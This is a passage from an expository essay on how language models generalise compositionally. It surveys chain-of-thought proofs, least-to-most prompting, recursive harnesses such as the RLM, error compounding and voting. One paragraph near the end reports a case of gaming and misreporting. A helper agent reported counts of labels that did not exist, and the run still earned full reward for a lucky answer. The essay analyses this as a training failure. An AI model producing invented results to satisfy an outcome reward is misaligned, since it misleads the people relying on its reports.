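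The proof uses one written step per gate. Take a circuit with two inputs, in which gate 3 computes NOT input 1 and gate 4 computes input 2 AND gate 3. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the transformer works as follows:

1. At the last input, the position code contains the instruction for gate 3: apply NOT to item 1.
2. Attention fetches item 1, which is 0. The rest of the layer computes 1, and the transformer writes it down as item 3.
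3. The position code of item 3 contains the instruction for gate 4: apply AND to items 2 and 3.
4. Attention fetches 1 and 1, and the transformer writes 1, which is the answer.

Each written value is an ordinary input to the next step, so every step starts at the first layer, and the number of layers does not limit how many steps the calculation can take.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that letting a transformer write a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little to its power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds real power on serial problems. For an input of 1,000 words, these are on the order of 10 and 1,000 steps, respectively.

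Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help only by giving a network more information to learn from. Their task was to work out the combined effect of a series of reorderings of five items. Some networks learned to write each partial result and read it back. Others had the same partial results as training targets but couldn't read their own answers back. Only the first group did well. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five items.

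The theorem doesn't show that training will find the solution. Its proof also puts the circuit's wiring into the position codes, so someone has already divided the problem into gates.

### Least-to-most prompting

Prompts that divide a problem came into use in 2022. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made two kinds of request to a version of GPT-3. The first asks the model to split a problem into easier ones, and the second asks it to solve these in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. They did no further training. For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk", the steps are:

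| Part | Answer |
|---|---|
| look right | RTURN LOOK |
| look around right | the previous answer four times (8 actions) |
| look around right thrice | the previous answer three times (24 actions) |
| walk | WALK |
| whole command | 24 actions, then WALK |

The full answer has 25 actions, compared with 22 in the longest training answers in SCAN's length test, but each line needs only one small operation. The next table compares this method with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show written reasoning without a first step that splits the problem. In the last-letter task, the model has to join the last letters of a list of words after seeing examples with two and three words.

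| Test | Examples with answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length test | 16.7% | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Last letters, 4 words | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

On SCAN, written reasoning helped only when the model also divided the command into parts. The model then scored 99.7%, which memorised answers can't explain, because the same model scored about 16% with the other prompts.

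However, people supplied much of the structure. The prompts contained 8 examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them, and Zhou and colleagues chose the 14 to cover the full meaning of the language. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) points out that so few examples are enough because SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules. Ordinary language has no comparably short list of rules. The model could also split a command correctly and still get the wrong result. In one of the 13 errors on the length test, it had to repeat a four-part sequence three times and wrote nine parts instead of twelve.

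### Harnesses that divide the work

In least-to-most prompting, a fixed procedure decides when to split a problem and when to solve the parts. Newer systems let the model write that procedure itself. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study how the harness, the program around a language model, affects generalisation. A common design adds every action and its result to one growing transcript, which the model has to read before each new action. On a long task, this transcript soon looks like nothing in the training data. Three techniques can prevent this:

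- **Context offloading** keeps a long text in a file or a program variable. The model reads only the parts that it prints.
- **Tool calls made from code** let the model write a program that uses its tools as functions. The results can stay in variables, so the model doesn't have to read or copy them all.
- **Sub-calls** send a prompt to a fresh copy of a language model, which returns its answer without seeing the main transcript.

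The Recursive Language Model (RLM) combines written steps, programs and repeated calls. A root model writes Python code that can call a language model as often as necessary, for instance inside a loop.

A task from the benchmark OOLONG shows how this works. The input is a long list of general-knowledge questions, each of which belongs to one of six categories, such as "location" or "human being". The model has to determine which of two categories is more common, but the list doesn't show the categories. In one training run, the list had 787 questions. The root model wrote a program that split the list into batches of up to 20, sent each batch to a sub-call for labelling and counted the labels. Including one trial call, this took 41 sub-calls. In a test with 6,374 questions, the model wrote essentially the same program, this time with 319 batches and two trial calls. The list was about eight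 times as long, but no sub-call had to label more than 20 questions.

Zhang and colleagues call such a run "locally in-distribution", meaning that the task as a whole is new but each call to the model gets an input of a kind it can already handle. Despite the name, they don't require that similar inputs occurred in training, only that the model can solve them reliably, so without an independent check the term could just mean "successful". As checks, they compare the root model's programs in training and testing and measure accuracy on the sub-tasks. On OOLONG, the trained model's sub-calls labelled 85.6% of questions correctly in training tasks and 83.7% in the longer test tasks.

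They also derive a bound on how much performance can drop on new tasks. If the best possible score is 1, then

score on new tasks ≥ 1 − training shortfall − change in root behaviour − change in execution

The change in root behaviour measures how differently the root model chooses its programs on the new tasks. The change in execution measures how much worse the same programs perform on those tasks. If the three terms are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, the score is at least 0.80. The formula separates these two sources of failure, but it can't be used to predict whether either change will be small.

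### From short tasks to long ones

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They compared four set-ups. The bare model reads the whole text and answers. Pi is a coding harness that uses shell commands and can start helper agents one at a time. A code-only harness offloads the text but cannot make sub-calls. The fourth set-up is the RLM, where they trained only the root model's output. The table shows average scores on the long tasks, out of 1, before and after training on a mixture of all six short tasks.

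| Long test task | Length compared with training | Bare model | Pi | Code only | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (locating passages) | 64× | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.33 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks (following links) | 2–8× | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| LongBench Pro (mixed questions) | 8× | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG (comparing categories) | 8× | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
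| OOLONG-Pairs (listing pairs) | 4× | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval (choosing an answer) | 16× | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

When they trained on each task separately, the bare model often learned the short version better than the harnesses did, but the improvement didn't carry over to longer texts.

The code-only results show which tasks depend on code and which on sub-calls. An ordinary program can follow links in a graph, and a program that searches a short list for a name can also search a long one. In one GraphWalks example, the RLM solved the task with a single line of text search and no sub-calls. Deciding whether the answer to a question is a person or a place requires understanding language, and on that task the code-only harness dropped to zero while the RLM improved.

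The table's comparison with the bare model is less fair than it looks. The model's context window holds about 262,000 tokens, and the MRCRv2 texts have two to four million. The researchers stretched the window with a standard technique, but the model still scored zero on every example above two million tokens. They also told the bare model to answer directly and turned off extended reasoning during training, so some of the gap may come from written steps in general. OOLONG-Pairs is a better comparison because its 32,000 tokens fit easily in the window. The RLM still led on that test, by 0.75 to 0.28, but it has only 20 questions.

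The harness also helped with transfer between subjects. In one example, the root model ranked 300 tweets by how well they matched a description. It requested a score from 1 to 10 for each tweet and sorted the results. It later used the same program to rank 300 conversations between people and chatbots. Only the sub-calls processed the subject matter, so the root model's job hardly changed. After training on the six short tasks, which included neither kind of text, the RLM's average on ranking conversations rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and the bare model's from 0.04 to 0.08, though both scores are still low. The sub-calls can also become less reliable in a new subject. After training on a task about writing style, they scored 79 at telling relevant from irrelevant documents in that subject but only 67 in mathematics, on a scale where 50 is chance.

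### What RLM-27B learned

Real tasks often have no short version to train on, so Zhang and colleagues made artificial tasks for eight difficult benchmarks. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 examined separate examples and earlier attempts, worked out a program that could solve the task, and built an artificial task that the same kind of program would solve. Three of these artificial tasks used stored answers in place of sub-calls, so training took less compute. The researchers then collected about 8,000 successful runs of the root model and trained Qwen3.8-27B to imitate them.

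The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5 points in the RLM harness, 26.9% more than the original model's 46.1 in the same harness, and used about half as many tokens. Without any harness, the original model averaged 30.5.

Most of the gain came from benchmarks whose question wording was already in the artificial training tasks:

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Test questions that share 13 consecutive words with a training question |
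|---|---|---|
| LooGLE-v2 | 30.6 | 197 of 206 |
| CTC-Bench | 20.7 | 535 of 535 |
| ExpertLongBench | 18.1 | 350 of 350 |
| CorpusQA | 13.2 | 81 of 81 |
| OOLONG-Real | 9.9 | 232 of 577 |
| LongReason | 4.8 | 0 of 794 |
| OBLIQ-Bench | 1.7 | 0 of 151 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.1 | 0 of 830 |

The average gain is 18.5 points for the first five and 2.2 for the last three. The shared words are instructions and question templates, and the documents were different, so the model can't have memorised the answers. LongReason also had little room for improvement, because the original model already scored 85.3. Still, the pattern suggests that RLM-27B mainly learned to recognise a type of task and apply a program it had practised for it. This is a useful form of recombination, but weak evidence that the model can break an unfamiliar type of task into parts.

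Training on the six short tasks, which were not designed for these benchmarks, raised the same model's average by only 2.4 points. A model must be able to use the structure to benefit from it. The weaker Qwen3-30B scored lower in the untrained RLM harness (15.3) than with no harness (22.6), and training on short tasks raised its score only to 22.3.

### Errors that build up

Dividing a task into steps creates more places for it to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p, the errors are independent and a single error ruins the result, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. With p = 0.99, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a run of 1,000 almost never. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to s:

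number of steps = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and this rises to 693 steps at 99.9%. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore allow a task ten times as long.

A model's errors are often not independent, however. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The more of a model's earlier answers they replaced with wrong ones, the more mistakes it made later, even though the right procedure hadn't changed. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not.

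Zhang and colleagues also found that RLM-27B did worse when it worked through several tasks in one long transcript. They chose 87 tasks on which it scored 97.5% and joined them in random sets of four, where each correct answer unlocks the next task. If its errors were independent, it would solve about 90% of the sets (0.975⁴), or somewhat more because it had two attempts at each task. It solved 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in one transcript. Telling it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole harness lowered this to 47.2%, but training it on artificial examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%.

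Some ways of dividing a task don't make errors build up in this way. On OOLONG, about one label in six was wrong, which would ruin almost any long chain of steps. But in the test with 6,374 questions, the model counted 1,442 answers as human beings and 568 as entities, and scattered mistakes are unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

Where every step does matter, a harness can repeat the calls and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The harness repeated each call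 until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the right answer is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one decision in a million is wrong, which gives the whole puzzle a 34% chance of success. A lead of four raises this to 99%. The actual model had a p above 0.99 and completed a run without error using a lead of three.

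Voting removes only scattered errors. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one at some step, more votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues found that some steps went wrong much more often than chance would predict, and they reduced these failures by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. They also supplied the strategy and the division into single moves themselves, and they say that finding good divisions automatically is an open problem.

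### Wrong divisions and tasks that do not divide

A model can learn a bad way to divide a task when training rewards only the final answer. In one OOLONG training run, Pi asked a helper to count the lines labelled "numeric value", although the file contained no labels. The helper reported 12 such lines and one for the other category. Pi answered that numeric values were more common, which happened to be right and earned the full score. On a file eight times longer, Pi sent the same requests, received the same two numbers and gave the same answer, which was now wrong. The two runs were 92% similar by Zhang and colleagues' measure, so a run's similarity to one seen in training is not evidence that its steps are correct.

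Other tasks are hard to divide. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM* (2025) separates three sources of error: links between parts that end up in different pieces, confusion that grows with the length of the input, and mistakes in combining the results. If confusion grows with the square of the length, cutting a text into ten equal pieces reduces the total from 100 units to 10. This is worthwhile only if few important links cross the cuts. To find two statements that contradict each other, a system may have to compare every piece with every other, which means 4,950 pairs for 100 pieces. CTC-Bench includes tasks of this kind, and RLM-27B scored only 39.8 on it even after targeted training.

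Leaving out earlier text can also hurt performance. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, models did far better when the harness preserved their earlier reasoning, because their earlier attempts were evidence about the rules. Answering a batch of OOLONG questions doesn't require this history. Someone, or the model itself, therefore has to know which information each step requires.

### Is this the structure that the 2018 paper called for?

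There is a good case that a harness is a relational inductive bias, because it constrains which entities interact and how. In the OOLONG example, only questions in the same batch of 20 can affect each other's labels. The same network processes every batch, just as a graph network applies one edge function to every edge. Battaglia and colleagues also suggested that programs could express recursion and control flow better than graphs.

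The details fit their proposal less well. The network inside the harness is an ordinary transformer, and nobody specified the entities or relations of each task in its architecture. The root model divided each task itself by writing code in a general programming language, and longer tasks used more calls. This is close to what Sutton recommended, a general method that can use more computation. People still gave the root model some guidance, through a prompt with instructions to plan a division and delegate the parts. But when Zhang and colleagues removed most of this advice and repeated the training on short tasks, the results stayed roughly the same on every task except MRCRv2.

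A program also guarantees consistency only in the steps it controls. A Python loop treats every batch alike, so the loop itself can't handle one arrangement of the batches and fail on another. But each sub-call can still fail wherever the network does. If the network interprets "John saw Mary" correctly but not "Mary saw John", calling it from a loop won't correct the error.

The harness results therefore support combining structure with learning, but not building relational structure into the network. Even on combining structure with learning, they support the 2018 paper only modestly, because if any program with reusable functions counts as the structure it called for, almost no successful system could have proved it wrong.
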